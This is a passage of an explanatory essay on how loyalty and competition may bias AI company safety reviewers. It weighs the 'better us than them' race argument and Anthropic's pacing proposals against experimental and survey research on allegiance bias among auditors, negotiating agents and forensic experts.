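Amodei proposed that every leading developer admit outside evaluators, as he pledged Anthropic would, and that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He also proposed that democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He did not ask for a halt. He acknowledged that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. He also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, which is the "better us than them" argument applied to countries.

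In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all quickly expressed support for the proposal. Altman said that pacing had already been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. Governments were hostile. President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Alberto concludes that the slowdown probably won't happen.

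Statements of support are easy to make, and a reviewer should not assume that OpenAI will wait just because Altman agrees with Amodei. But such statements are some evidence that a rival might wait if Anthropic did, so they should lower her estimate of q at least slightly. She also has to say which rival she means. Alberto thinks two American companies dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind to threaten their position soon. If he is right, a reviewer who cites China as a reason to release a model this month has to explain how a delay of a few weeks would give a Chinese company the lead.

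Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors could also lower its rivals' estimates of q, because a rival that slows down to improve its safeguards has less reason to fear that Anthropic will race ahead. But the promise only works if each company can find out what the others are doing. Otherwise they may all keep going while waiting for proof that another has stopped.

### Whether careful developers sped up the race

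Critics think the argument helped create the race that its proponents now cite as a reason to continue. Every new company at the frontier gives the others another rival to worry about. To stay there, a careful company has to train models as capable as anyone's and raise the money for them from investors who expect a return.

Suppose that releasing one model makes competitors hurry, so that the chance of a rival taking the lead if the company later holds back rises from 50 to 80 per cent. If the other risks stay at 10 and 2 per cent, the maximum risk the company will accept from its next model rises from 6 to 8.4 per cent. The company can then justify a more dangerous release next year by citing a race that its own earlier release sped up.

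Karpf (2026) makes a related complaint in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He welcomes Amodei's warning about commercial incentives but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. The company is preparing to sell shares to the public, claims a potential market of $30 trillion and has had two profitable quarters in a row. Karpf argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation can change what companies find profitable, and he questions whether the industry should regulate itself.

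Others see the change to Anthropic's policy as evidence that competition weakens a careful company's commitments. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and that many now expect it to do little for safety that would interfere with its business plans. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. Anthropic can reply that it said from the start that it would revise the policy, and that its board had to approve the changes. That fairly answers the charge that it broke a rule, but not the worry that its promises weaken as they become harder to keep.

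Amodei's defence is the race to the top, in which a careful company's success leads its rivals to compete on safety. He adds that Anthropic has studied the risks, informed the public and argued for regulation, even when people accused it of hype or of trying to write the rules in its own favour. The response to his essay gives his defence some support. The heads of competing companies took seriously a call to slow down from someone with a leading model, and they might have ignored the same call from a company without one.

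But if rivals respond to what a leading company does, they can speed up as well as slow down. Amodei's defence therefore undercuts any claim that the race would have gone the same way without Anthropic. Nobody can measure how much faster or slower it would have been, because we can't observe a world without the company. So neither Anthropic nor its critics can show whether its safety work made up for the competition it added.

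In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that the danger of AI depends on how developers build it, including whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster. This is a good reason to think some developers are safer than others, but it also limits how often a careful company can use the "better us than them" argument. If the company goes ahead every time a competitor might, it is no longer willing to hold a model back, and it loses part of what made it safer than its competitors.

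### Keeping the comparison separate from the safety finding

The argument may still be correct in a particular case. One company may be much more careful than its closest rival, and a reviewer who refused to consider this could recommend a delay that makes everyone less safe. But an advocacy threat concerns how far others can rely on a reviewer's judgment, and a compromised reviewer will sometimes be right. Courts don't let lawyers decide their own clients' cases for the same reason, even though lawyers are often right about them.

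Outsiders also use this argument. An American official who wants the United States to stay ahead of China may be as lenient towards an American model as anyone who works for its developer. But an outsider with no stake in which American company wins could at least assess all the companies by the same method. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

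Until then, a company could leave the comparison with rivals to its executives and ask safety staff only how dangerous the model is. Anthropic has partly done this. Under version 3.0, it publishes regular risk reports that must assess the absolute risk remaining after its safeguards and acknowledge when that risk is significant, even if Anthropic's own contribution to the total is small. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can't approve the report on their own. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, must also approve it. The company must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

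This separation is incomplete, because Anthropic's experts draft the same report in which the company explains why the benefits justify the risks. The extra approval also depends on someone noticing that the comparison with competitors mattered. Suppose a company normally accepts a risk of up to 4 per cent, and a reviewer would estimate a new model's risk at 5 per cent from the evidence alone. If her fear of a rival leads her to interpret unclear results more favourably and write 3.8 per cent, the model passes without any mention of competitors, and the board is never asked for the extra approval.

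A company could make this harder by having safety staff record their estimate of p, with reasons, before anyone discusses rivals or release dates. Different people would then estimate q, r and s, and the executives would sign the comparison. If the company published both the staff's estimate and the comparison, outsiders could see whether a release depended on the model's test results or on a low opinion of its rivals. The reviewer would still know which answer her managers hoped for, and she might lower her estimate to help them, or raise it if she expected them to accept too much risk.

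## Experiments on affiliation and honest judgment

A company can have its reviewer write down her risk estimate before anyone mentions rivals, but nobody can tell from the number how much her loyalties affected it. Experimenters can better estimate that effect by giving many people the same evidence, assigning each person to a side, and comparing the two groups' judgments. Some also pay people for accurate private estimates. Someone who slants her public report on purpose should drop the slant in private, while someone who believes her report will keep it.

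### Auditors working for a company or an investor

In the first of three experiments reported in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) recruited 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms, with an average of five years' experience in auditing. Each auditor read five short cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. In one, a sporting-goods chain had sold one-year, three-year and lifetime memberships for a total of $1.28 million and counted all of it as income for the current year. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half read that they were working for a potential outside investor. All of them said whether they accepted the company's accounting and what they thought the correct figures were.

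Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those working for an investor. Over five cases, the gap is less than half an approval per person. If the employer had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 4 per cent of such experiments (p = .037).

The auditors' own figures also favoured the company when it had hired them, but this result is harder to interpret. Moore and colleagues call it statistically insignificant and report a p-value of .081, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to a p-value of about .046. Either the reported p-value or the test statistic must be a misprint, and the evidence is weak whichever is correct.

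The auditors were also an unusual group, because all of them had recently moved from Arthur Andersen after its conviction for obstructing justice. Several worried that its fate reflected badly on them. They also signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias", and nine later asked the researchers to leave out their answers. Moore and colleagues think these circumstances made the auditors more suspicious than usual. That would help explain why they rejected nearly three-quarters of the accounts, when auditors in practice approve the vast majority. The researchers find it striking that the employer still made a difference.

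Nobody established the right answers to the five cases, so the gap shows that the employer affected the auditors' judgments but not which group judged better. An auditor who works for a nervous investor may be too strict. The result also might not replicate, because even if the real effect is as large as the one observed, a repeat with the same number of auditors would reach statistical significance only slightly more than half the time.

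Half the auditors in the experiment worked out their own figures before they said whether they accepted the company's, and the other half did so afterwards. The order made no significant difference. The experiment therefore does not support the common suggestion that reviewers should form their own view before reading anyone else's, though a safety team may have other good reasons to have its reviewer estimate a model's risk before she reads the developers' draft.

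### Paying people to be accurate

Moore and colleagues tested whether people believe their own slanted judgments. They recruited 112 people, mostly in their twenties, through newspapers and campus flyers, and divided them into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side. Everyone read the same information about E-Settle, a company that resolved disputes online. The buyer and seller each stated what they thought it was worth, and their agents either endorsed the figure or suggested changes. The buyer and seller then negotiated a price.

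Each agent also wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see. The agents had instructions to be as impartial as they could, and they would earn $3 if they came within $3 million of an expert valuation. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million.

On average, the sellers' agents privately valued it at $17.6 million and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. This gap is hard to explain as deliberate bias, because the agents could only lose money by slanting a figure their clients would never see.

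| Experiment | Buyers' agents' private valuation | Sellers' agents' private valuation | Actual gap | Gap the agents thought their roles had caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying the agents' pay | $9.8m | $17.6m | $7.8m | $1.0m |
| Varying how well agents knew clients | $11.3m | $16.5m | $5.2m | $1.8m |

The agents knew that their roles had influenced them but greatly underestimated the effect. In the experiment on pay, they accounted for only about an eighth of the gap. A reviewer who tries to allow for her own loyalty could make the same mistake, because she can correct only for the bias she notices. The agents also overestimated their own accuracy. In the later experiment, 57 per cent bet money that they were within $1.5 million of the experts, but only 25 per cent were.

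Moore and colleagues expected money to make the bias worse. Some agents received a fixed $9, some earned more if the price favoured their client, and some hoped their client would reward them with further business. The type of pay made no significant difference to their private valuations, and even agents on a fixed fee favoured their own side.

A safety researcher's shares could still matter. The experiment had only 56 agents, about nine for each combination of side and pay, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The agents also stood to gain only a few dollars, while an employee's shares may be most of her wealth.

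Pay did affect what the agents told their clients. Only 17 per cent of those hoping for further business endorsed their client's valuation unchanged, compared with about half of the others. The changes they proposed were mostly not a sign of independence, since two-thirds were more extreme than the client's figure, with higher prices for sellers and lower ones for buyers.

Another possible explanation for the private valuations is that the agents wanted to stay consistent with the advice they had just given their clients in public. Moore and colleagues accept this possibility but think working professionals would feel this pressure more strongly.

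If people mainly want to be consistent with what they have said publicly, a safety reviewer could protect her judgment by recording it before she takes any public position. Recording it early would help much less if taking a side changes how people read the evidence. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations because the agents always gave their public advice first.

### Getting to know the client

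The third experiment tested familiarity. Moore and colleagues again recruited 112 people and paid all the agents a fixed $9. Some agents never met their clients, some sat beside them but only exchanged paperwork, and some first spent a few minutes talking about their home towns, hobbies and families.

Sellers' agents again gave much higher private valuations than buyers' agents, but getting to know the client did not significantly increase the bias. This result counts against a simple account of the familiarity threat, in which people become biased because they like whoever they are judging. Working for someone seems to be enough to bias a person's judgment, even without friendship or a financial reward.

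The result is weaker evidence about long friendships, because a few minutes of conversation is very different from years of working together. Each group also had only about 19 agents. Agents who never met their clients leaned towards them by an average of $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the rest. Chance could explain that difference (p = .11), but with so few agents, the $1.4 million can't be distinguished from no bias either. Some contact with the client may therefore matter, even if friendly conversation adds little.

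The buyers and sellers, whose money depended on the sale price, also gave private valuations, which were $7.4 million apart. The gap between the agents' valuations was about 70 per cent as large, although the agents gained nothing from the sale price.

### Forensic experts and the side that hired them

Many of these participants were students or other young people playing unfamiliar roles, and a trained expert using a standard test might do better. To check this, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, trained 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to use two tests that American courts rely on when deciding whether to detain sex offenders beyond their sentences. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) gives a score out of 40 and requires some subjective judgments, such as whether a person is superficially charming.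 The Static-99R is more structured and leaves less room for opinion.

The experts returned about three weeks later for what they thought was paid consulting on a large legal case. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, each spent 15 minutes with a lawyer who claimed to work for either the prosecution or the defence. A forensic psychologist's blog post, *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013), describes what the lawyer told them. As a prosecutor, he said the offenders his office brought to trial were more likely than others to reoffend. As a defence lawyer, he said not every sex offender posed a high risk. In both roles, he hinted at more work if the consultation went well.

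All the experts then scored the same files, having been randomly assigned which side they believed they were working for. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. In the largest effect, the two groups' averages differed by 0.85 standard deviations (d = 0.85). If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no bias.

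In the three main cases, the prosecution's experts scored offenders about three points higher on the PCL-R than the defence's experts did. Pacific Standard reports that when the researchers paired each prosecution expert with each defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29 per cent of pairings. Ordinary error should produce a gap that large in that direction less than 3 per cent of the time. The effect on the Static-99R was smaller and was statistically significant in only one of four cases.

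Individual scores still overlapped a great deal. In one case, the prosecution's experts gave PCL-R scores from about 12 to 35 and the defence's from about 17 to 34, so an outsider could not have identified a biased expert from a single score. Even with the full data, the researchers found nothing in the experts' experience, specialism or attitude towards sex offenders that predicted which experts would be biased, so an employer would not know whom to screen out.

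Afterwards, the researchers sent the experts their scores so they could compare themselves with their colleagues. The experts accepted that allegiance could bias people but thought it mostly affected others. Those in public institutions suspected private practitioners of bias, and experienced experts and newcomers suspected each other. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, call this a "blind spot". Other forensic evaluators seem to share it. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, a review of bias in the field, reports that evaluators see more bias in their peers than in themselves and trust willpower and introspection to correct that bias.

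Opposing experts in real trials had often given scores that suited whoever hired them, but court records could not show whether working for a side changed their scores or lawyers had chosen experts who already agreed with them. The experiment assigned experts to sides at random, so selection cannot explain the gap it found. Both processes may operate at an AI company, because safety staff choose an employer they believe in and then spend years working for it.

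A later experiment found a narrower effect. Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter asked 100 experts on witness suggestibility to review a police interview with a five-year-old girl in an invented abuse case. When the police had asked badly leading questions, the experts planned much the same testimony whichever side had hired them. Their planned testimony favoured their own side only when the interview was reasonably good. Even then, which side had hired them did not significantly affect their ratings of the interview's quality or the child's accuracy. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* describes these results, but its title nearly reverses the main one.

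This partly supports the view that bias mostly affects unclear cases. It also suggests that an expert can rate the evidence fairly and still choose which parts of it to emphasise. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a survey in which defence evaluators preferred to report reoffending rates over five years and to stress uncertainty, while prosecution evaluators preferred rates over ten years. The survey cannot rule out that the evaluators had these preferences before they were hired. Someone who writes a system card has similar choices. She could accurately report either a model's success rate on its first attempt or its best result in ten.

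### Whether disclosure helps

A company could disclose interests that might bias its staff without their noticing, but Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) warn in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can backfire. People don't discount biased advice enough, and advisers who have disclosed a conflict may feel free to exaggerate more.

Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail. He and his colleagues had 147 students guess how much money was in six jars of coins, worth $18.16 on average. Some students were advisers, who could examine each jar closely before suggesting a value. The others were estimators, who received a suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from a metre away, and earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and the estimators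 learned of this in only half of those cases. All the advisers could earn a small bonus for an accurate private estimate.

| Average | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

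When the conflict was disclosed, advisers raised their suggestions by another $4. Estimators trusted them less, but the gap between suggestion and guess grew by only about $2.50. The average guess was very close to the jars' true value, but the typical individual guess was further off because some estimators ignored the advice and others followed it.

The jars were an imperfect test because students without a conflict tended to guess too low, so exaggerated advice sometimes moved estimators towards the right answer by accident. Cain and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 126 advisers suggested sale prices for four houses to 135 estimators, each of whom kept the same adviser throughout. On average, advisers suggested about $204,000 when their interests matched those of the estimators, $236,000 when they had a hidden conflict, and $255,000 when they had to disclose the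 conflict in their own handwriting. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined two explanations: advisers exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and they feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

Both explanations mainly describe deliberate exaggeration. The advisers' private estimates of the coins hardly differed, so most of them knew that their suggestions were too high. E-Settle's agents seem to have believed their slanted valuations. Unlike the coin advisers, who only had a reason to want a high guess, the agents had a client to serve. A company's value is also easier to argue about than the number of coins in a jar. A sincere safety reviewer is more like the agents, so she may not exaggerate further just because the company has published her interests.

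She would still have reason to worry about how readers use the disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory experiments have produced conflicting results on whether disclosure works. They argue that it works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Readers of a system card have to decide how far to discount the word of someone who is probably telling the truth as she sees it, and they can't work that out from a list of her shares.

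In *Does Disclosure of Conflict of Interest Increase or Decrease Bias?*, Jamal, Marshall and Tan (2016) found that the effect of disclosure on experienced valuers depended on whom the conflict favoured. When a valuer's conflict of interest favoured the current client, disclosing it increased the bias towards that client. When the valuer had an incentive to act against the client, valuations still moved in the client's favour, and disclosure made no further difference. Jamal and colleagues think these valuers were signalling their duty to the client. An employee who disclosed an interest in a rival company might likewise feel she had to prove her loyalty to her employer.

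In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy extended the coin-jar experiment to advisers with reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make a conflict of interest worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But the public can't switch to another reviewer if it distrusts the one who assessed a model.

Disclosure is still useful, because a regulator who learns that a reviewer owns shares can ask someone else to judge the model, an option the estimators in these experiments did not have.

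### Accountability, fixed rules and arguing the other side

Moral seduction theory predicts that people think more critically when they have to answer to someone whose opinion they can't guess. Earlier experiments support at least part of this prediction. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman cite research by Philip Tetlock in which people who had to answer to someone with known preferences moved towards that person's view. They also cite an experiment in which auditors who felt accountable to a client were more likely to issue a favourable report than those who felt accountable to others in their own firm.

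An audit firm can use that result by making auditors answer to colleagues who have no stake in the client, but at an AI company, the reviewer's colleagues work for the company whose model she is judging. To find readers whose views she couldn't guess, she would probably have to look outside the company, and even there she might guess correctly that a critic of the industry wanted her to object.

Accountability may also come too late to prevent bias. E-Settle's agents earned more if their private valuations agreed with the opinions of experts they had never met. They could not have known which answer the experts preferred, but their valuations were still biased. This form of accountability was weak because the agents never had to explain their reasoning, and they had already taken a side. An outside reader might do more good by questioning a safety reviewer before she reaches a conclusion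 than by reading her finished report.

Clearer rules are another option. The forensic experts showed less bias on the Static-99R, and CONCEPT Professional Training's *Why Do Forensic Experts Disagree?* reports that evaluators agree more when instruments have explicit, objective scoring rules. Fixed rules leave each evaluator fewer choices to slant, though agreement does not prove impartiality, since colleagues can share a bias. Training alone did not prevent the bias in the forensic experiment, where every expert had just spent two days learning both tests from recognised authorities.

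A safety team could apply this by deciding, before it tests a model, how many attempts to allow, which tools to provide and which score would cause concern. These rules would not help much with a danger the team had not anticipated. A person who hoped for a release could also set the threshold too high when writing them.

People can also try to correct their judgment by considering the opposite. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* describes one version, in which participants write at least three arguments for the conclusion they don't hold. A reviewer who thought a model was safe would write at least three arguments that it is dangerous.

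The exercise may work for reasons that have little to do with seeing the evidence more clearly. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review of such methods, suggests that people may average two answers, or become less certain and choose a middle answer. Either would help a reviewer who had been far too optimistic. But if she had correctly judged a model to be very dangerous, writing three reasons to think it safe could make her estimate less accurate.

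Results so far are modest. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* reports a test of the exercise on people whose ratings of a supplier an earlier high figure had inflated. The exercise lowered their average rating for cost from 6.21 to 5.75 but had no clear effect on their rating for service. The change in the cost rating was statistically significant only because the researchers tested for a change in one direction.

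A similar intervention failed in a recent experiment on police investigations. *What happened and what proves you wrong?* asked some of its 293 participants to try to disprove their own beliefs, some to concentrate on the evidence instead of a particular suspect, and some to do both. None of these instructions helped them judge an innocent suspect's guilt more accurately. Participants answered more than 95 per cent of the attention checks correctly, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The researchers suspect that the instructions were too brief and that people need a sustained, structured process.

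In *Nudging accurate scientific communication*, participants imagined working under social pressure to produce either accurate or "salesworthy" research. The pressure to sell strengthened their preference for positive results, while the pressure to be accurate had little effect. Imagined pressure is a poor substitute for pressure from a real manager, but the result gives little reason to think that telling reviewers to be objective will counter a company's need for good news.

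### How far the results apply to safety staff

The best-supported finding is that working for a side can change what people sincerely conclude. E-Settle's agents showed large differences in two experiments, even though they were paid for accuracy, and the forensic experts showed a similar pattern with real files and professional tests. The evidence that pay and friendship make no difference is much weaker, because it comes from small groups whose members earned a few dollars or talked for a few minutes. The auditors' eight-point gap is too close to chance to be strong evidence on its own.

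Most participants also worked in adversarial settings, where someone else represented the other side. An agent may favor the seller partly because the buyer has an agent too, and an expert witness can expect the opposing lawyer to challenge her. A safety reviewer isn't supposed to argue for her company, and that may make her more careful. But a court hears from experts for both sides, while there may be nobody who is paid to argue that a new AI model is dangerous.

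The bias might be stronger or weaker in a real job than in an experiment. Murrie and Boccaccini's team expected it to be stronger in court, because experts there may work with a lawyer for months and choose which evidence to seek. A safety tester works with the model's developers for at least as long and has similar choices about evidence. But *A Review of Experimental and Archival Conflicts-of-Interest Research in Auditing* (Nelson, 2005) describes auditors as weighing their reasons to please a client against their reasons to resist. Experiments with invented roles leave out most of the reasons to resist, such as lawsuits, professional discipline and a damaged reputation. Moore and colleagues say the lack of any punishment for fraud is perhaps the most serious limit on applying their results to real life.

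None of the experiments measured long-held belief in a mission. E-Settle's agents, for example, had no reason to think that a high price would make the world safer. The results make it plausible that a stronger commitment would also affect judgment, but they can't show how much. Nor can they show which way it would push a safety researcher, because she may feel loyal to the company, to the cause of preventing a catastrophe, or to both. To find out, researchers would first have to measure how strongly she identifies with each, as surveys have tried to measure how strongly auditors identify with their clients.

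A better experiment would give safety staff at several companies the same test results and randomly vary which developer was named. If people judged a model less dangerous when they thought their own employer had made it, the difference would measure their bias directly. If each person judged one model, researchers would need about 115 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one among the auditors. They would need fewer if each person judged several models attributed to different developers.

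The participants would have to believe the labels, though, and people who know their own company's models well might not. Murrie and Boccaccini have a similar problem with forensic experts. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that even if they ran a follow-up without deception, "nobody's going to believe it".

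## Surveys of how auditors identify with those they judge

An experiment that lasts an afternoon can't reproduce the attachment an auditor forms to a client over ten years. Survey researchers measure the attachments that working auditors already have, and check whether more attached auditors give way to their clients more readily. They call this kind of attachment "identification", meaning the degree to which people treat membership of an organisation as part of who they are.

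### Measuring identification

In 1992, Fred Mael and Blake Ashforth published a widely used questionnaire on how strongly people identify with an organisation. People rate how far they agree that criticism of the organisation feels like a personal insult, that its successes are their own, and that they usually say "we" rather than "they" when they talk about it. Researchers can ask external auditors the same questions about a client.

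None of these statements mentions pay. A contractor could earn his whole income from one company and disagree with all of them, while an employee who sold her shares years ago could agree with every one. Identification therefore resembles mission belief more than a financial interest does, but the two still differ. Mission belief is an opinion about the world, so a safety researcher could believe in the mission of a company she disliked, or love the company and doubt its mission. But someone who joined because she thinks the company's success makes everyone safer will probably feel that its successes are hers.

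### External auditors and their clients

Bamber and Iyer (2007), in *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity*, surveyed 252 practising auditors. They found that auditors identify with their clients, and that those who identified more were more likely to go along with the client's preferred position. Experienced auditors were less likely to do so. Bamber and Iyer also see some value in closeness, because an auditor who barely knows a client can't plan a good audit.

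Bamber and Iyer's result held up in Sweden. For *Påverkar en identifiering med klienterna revisorers oberoende?*, Öhman and Svanberg (2015) sent a questionnaire to a random sample of 600 auditors at smaller firms. Only 141 returned complete answers, a response rate of 24 per cent. On average, these auditors had 17 years' experience and had worked for their largest client for ten years.

The auditors' identification with their clients averaged 2.73 on a five-point scale, slightly below the midpoint, with a standard deviation of 0.69. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 35 per cent of the auditors scored above the midpoint. Those who identified more with their clients were more likely to accept the clients' accounting uncritically. They also admitted to more shortcuts, such as skimming documents or signing off work too early, although most respondents said they rarely took them.

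Auditors with longer engagements identified more with their clients, but auditors did not identify more with their more important clients. If identification were only a form of financial dependence, auditors should have identified most with the clients who mattered most to their income.

A client's leaders can also affect auditors' objectivity. Svanberg, Öhman and Neidermeyer (2017) surveyed 198 auditors in Sweden about transformational leadership, a style in which leaders inspire people with a vision of what they could achieve together. Auditors who saw more of it in a client's managers were less objective, and identification with the client explained only part of the relationship. A chief executive who describes an AI company's work as a turning point in history may therefore affect the objectivity of a reviewer who would score low on Mael and Ashforth's identification questionnaire.

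These correlations can't show that identification causes leniency. An auditor who gives in to a client for some other reason may later decide that he likes the client, since that is more comfortable than thinking himself weak. Or he may like the client and agree with it because it is well run, in which case he is right to accept its accounts. In the Swedish survey, the same people reported their attachment and their shortcuts. Auditors who answer frankly will admit to more of both, which could create a correlation even if neither affects the other.

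Questionnaires are also poor at detecting bias that people don't notice. An auditor can report skimming a document, but not being too easily convinced by one he read carefully. The experiments on assigned roles deal with some of these problems.

### Internal auditors and their employers

Safety staff are employees, so the more relevant question is whether internal auditors who identify strongly with their employer judge it more leniently. Much of the research on this question concerns internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors and fraud. *An Understanding of the Differences between Internal and External Auditors* (Burt, 2014) describes internal auditors as both watchdogs and trusted insiders. An internal auditor may advise a manager on designing one control and then audit another that the same manager supervises.

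Studies have produced mixed results on whether internal auditors are more lenient than external auditors. Burt cites archival research by Bedard and Graham (2011), who found that internal auditors typically classified control weaknesses as less severe than external auditors did. But Burt also cites an experiment, *The effects of employer and client identification* (Stefaniak, Houston and Cornell, 2012), which found that internal auditors could be less lenient than external auditors about a particular weakness.

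One possible explanation is that internal auditors face consequences for calling a real weakness serious, because they have to keep working with the managers responsible, but face none in an experiment. If so, the archival result may reflect intimidation or self-interest more than loyalty. Neither comparison separates the effect of loyalty from the effects of other differences between the two groups, such as training and knowledge of the company.

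*Management's Reporting Motives and the Leniency of Auditors' Internal Control Evaluations* (Commerford, Mullis and Stefaniak, 2023) allows a more useful comparison because it includes a third group, outsourced internal auditors, who work for outside firms. They identified with the company about as much as its in-house auditors did, but on average they judged its controls more leniently. The auditors' different positions may explain this gap, but the participants had chosen their own careers, so differences between the kinds of people who take each job could also explain it.

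Commerford and colleagues also varied management's motive. External auditors were more lenient when the motive was less self-serving. The researchers attribute this to external auditors becoming attached to a client through its managers and then trying to protect those managers. They found no evidence that the motive affected in-house auditors, or that in-house auditors' attachment to the company came through its managers.

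This finding matters for the argument "better us than them", which gives a manager an unselfish reason to want a release. A safety researcher loyal to the organisation might see a dangerous flaw as a threat to the organisation and insist on fixing it. If she is loyal mainly to a chief executive whose motives she admires, she may respond more like the external auditors.

Loyalty to an employer may make an internal assessor either lenient or strict, and the comparisons between groups don't show which is more common. To find out, researchers need to compare internal auditors who identify strongly with an employer with others who identify less strongly with the same one. The surveys of external auditors give some reason to suspect that loyal safety staff are lenient, but not enough reason to assume it.

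Insiders may also hear about more problems. Burt expected employees to tell an internal auditor more than an external one, particularly about serious weaknesses. Reporting a fault to anyone can get an employee into trouble, but reporting it to an outsider can also feel like betraying the company. An engineer might similarly mention a failed safety test to a colleague but not to a visiting assessor. A slightly biased assessor who knows about the failure could reach a better conclusion than an impartial one who doesn't.

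Insiders can find it hard to call some problems serious even when they know about them. Gramling and Schneider (2018), in *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency*, asked internal auditors to judge either a fault in a specific process or a fault in the "tone at the top", the example senior managers set. The auditors were less likely to rate the problem with senior managers as a material weakness, the most serious grade, even though it could affect the whole company. By analogy, a safety reviewer may find it easier to report a faulty filter than to report that executives don't take filters seriously.

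### The profession as a rival loyalty

An auditor also belongs to a profession, and loyalty to it might counteract loyalty to a client. It seemed to in Bamber and Iyer's American survey, where auditors who identified more with the profession were less likely to give in to a client. Öhman and Svanberg found no such effect in Sweden, even though their respondents identified more with the profession (3.31 on the five-point scale) than with their clients.

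The two results may not conflict, because the Swedish survey could easily have missed a modest benefit. With 141 people, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a simple correlation of about 0.23, whereas a survey of 252 has the same chance of detecting one of about 0.18.

Professional identity may also protect auditors' objectivity only when something brings it to mind. Bauer (2011) draws this argument from social identity theory, which explains how belonging to groups shapes behaviour, and notes a claim that auditors' professional identity has become less salient in recent years. Burt cites an older study in which members of the Institute of Internal Auditors resisted threats to their objectivity when researchers drew attention to their membership. An easy way to bring that identity to mind is to have an auditor reread the profession's code before judging a control.

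An AI company has no equally obvious text to ask a safety researcher to reread. Her employer's safety framework would remind her of the company. No licensing body admits people to AI safety work or can expel them from it, so a researcher who slants a finding may lose her reputation but not a licence.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes AI safety as a field that built its own institutions because universities and journals were too slow. Researchers train on dedicated programmes, get grants from a small circle of donors and often publish on the forum LessWrong without formal peer review. Joining the more selective AI Alignment Forum requires the trust of existing members, and working on the subject professionally isn't enough. These arrangements help decide who belongs, as a profession does, but they give outsiders little assurance that a member will be impartial.

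Many of safety researchers' peers outside their employers are also their friends or partners. The founder of METR, a non-profit that tests leading models, and several of its researchers came from the companies that build those models. Sources for the magazine Transformer generally thought people handled these ties in good faith, but the magazine argues that the ties at least create the appearance of conflicts of interest. Transformer discloses a tie of its own, as its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also one of the field's largest donors.

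Peers can act as a counterweight only if they are willing to disagree with the employer. In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned, staff at several AI companies discussed the risks in encrypted chats and at private dinners, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Some had formed a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to push for stronger safeguards. In July, more than 1,000 employees had already signed a petition for a mechanism to slow AI development, according to Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*. These networks could give a reviewer the courage to recommend a delay, but they would be less help in showing that she was impartial, because many of their members have already taken a side.

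Insularity could therefore make safety staff too strict as well as too lenient. Transformer quotes a paper expressing concern that a close-knit group of researchers may over-interpret AI behaviour as "rogue" because they already expect it. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* analysed the concerns of nearly 4,000 AI researchers and found that most raised everyday problems with how people use AI rather than human extinction. An assessor from the wider field would bring different assumptions, though perhaps less expertise.

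### Surveys of AI company staff

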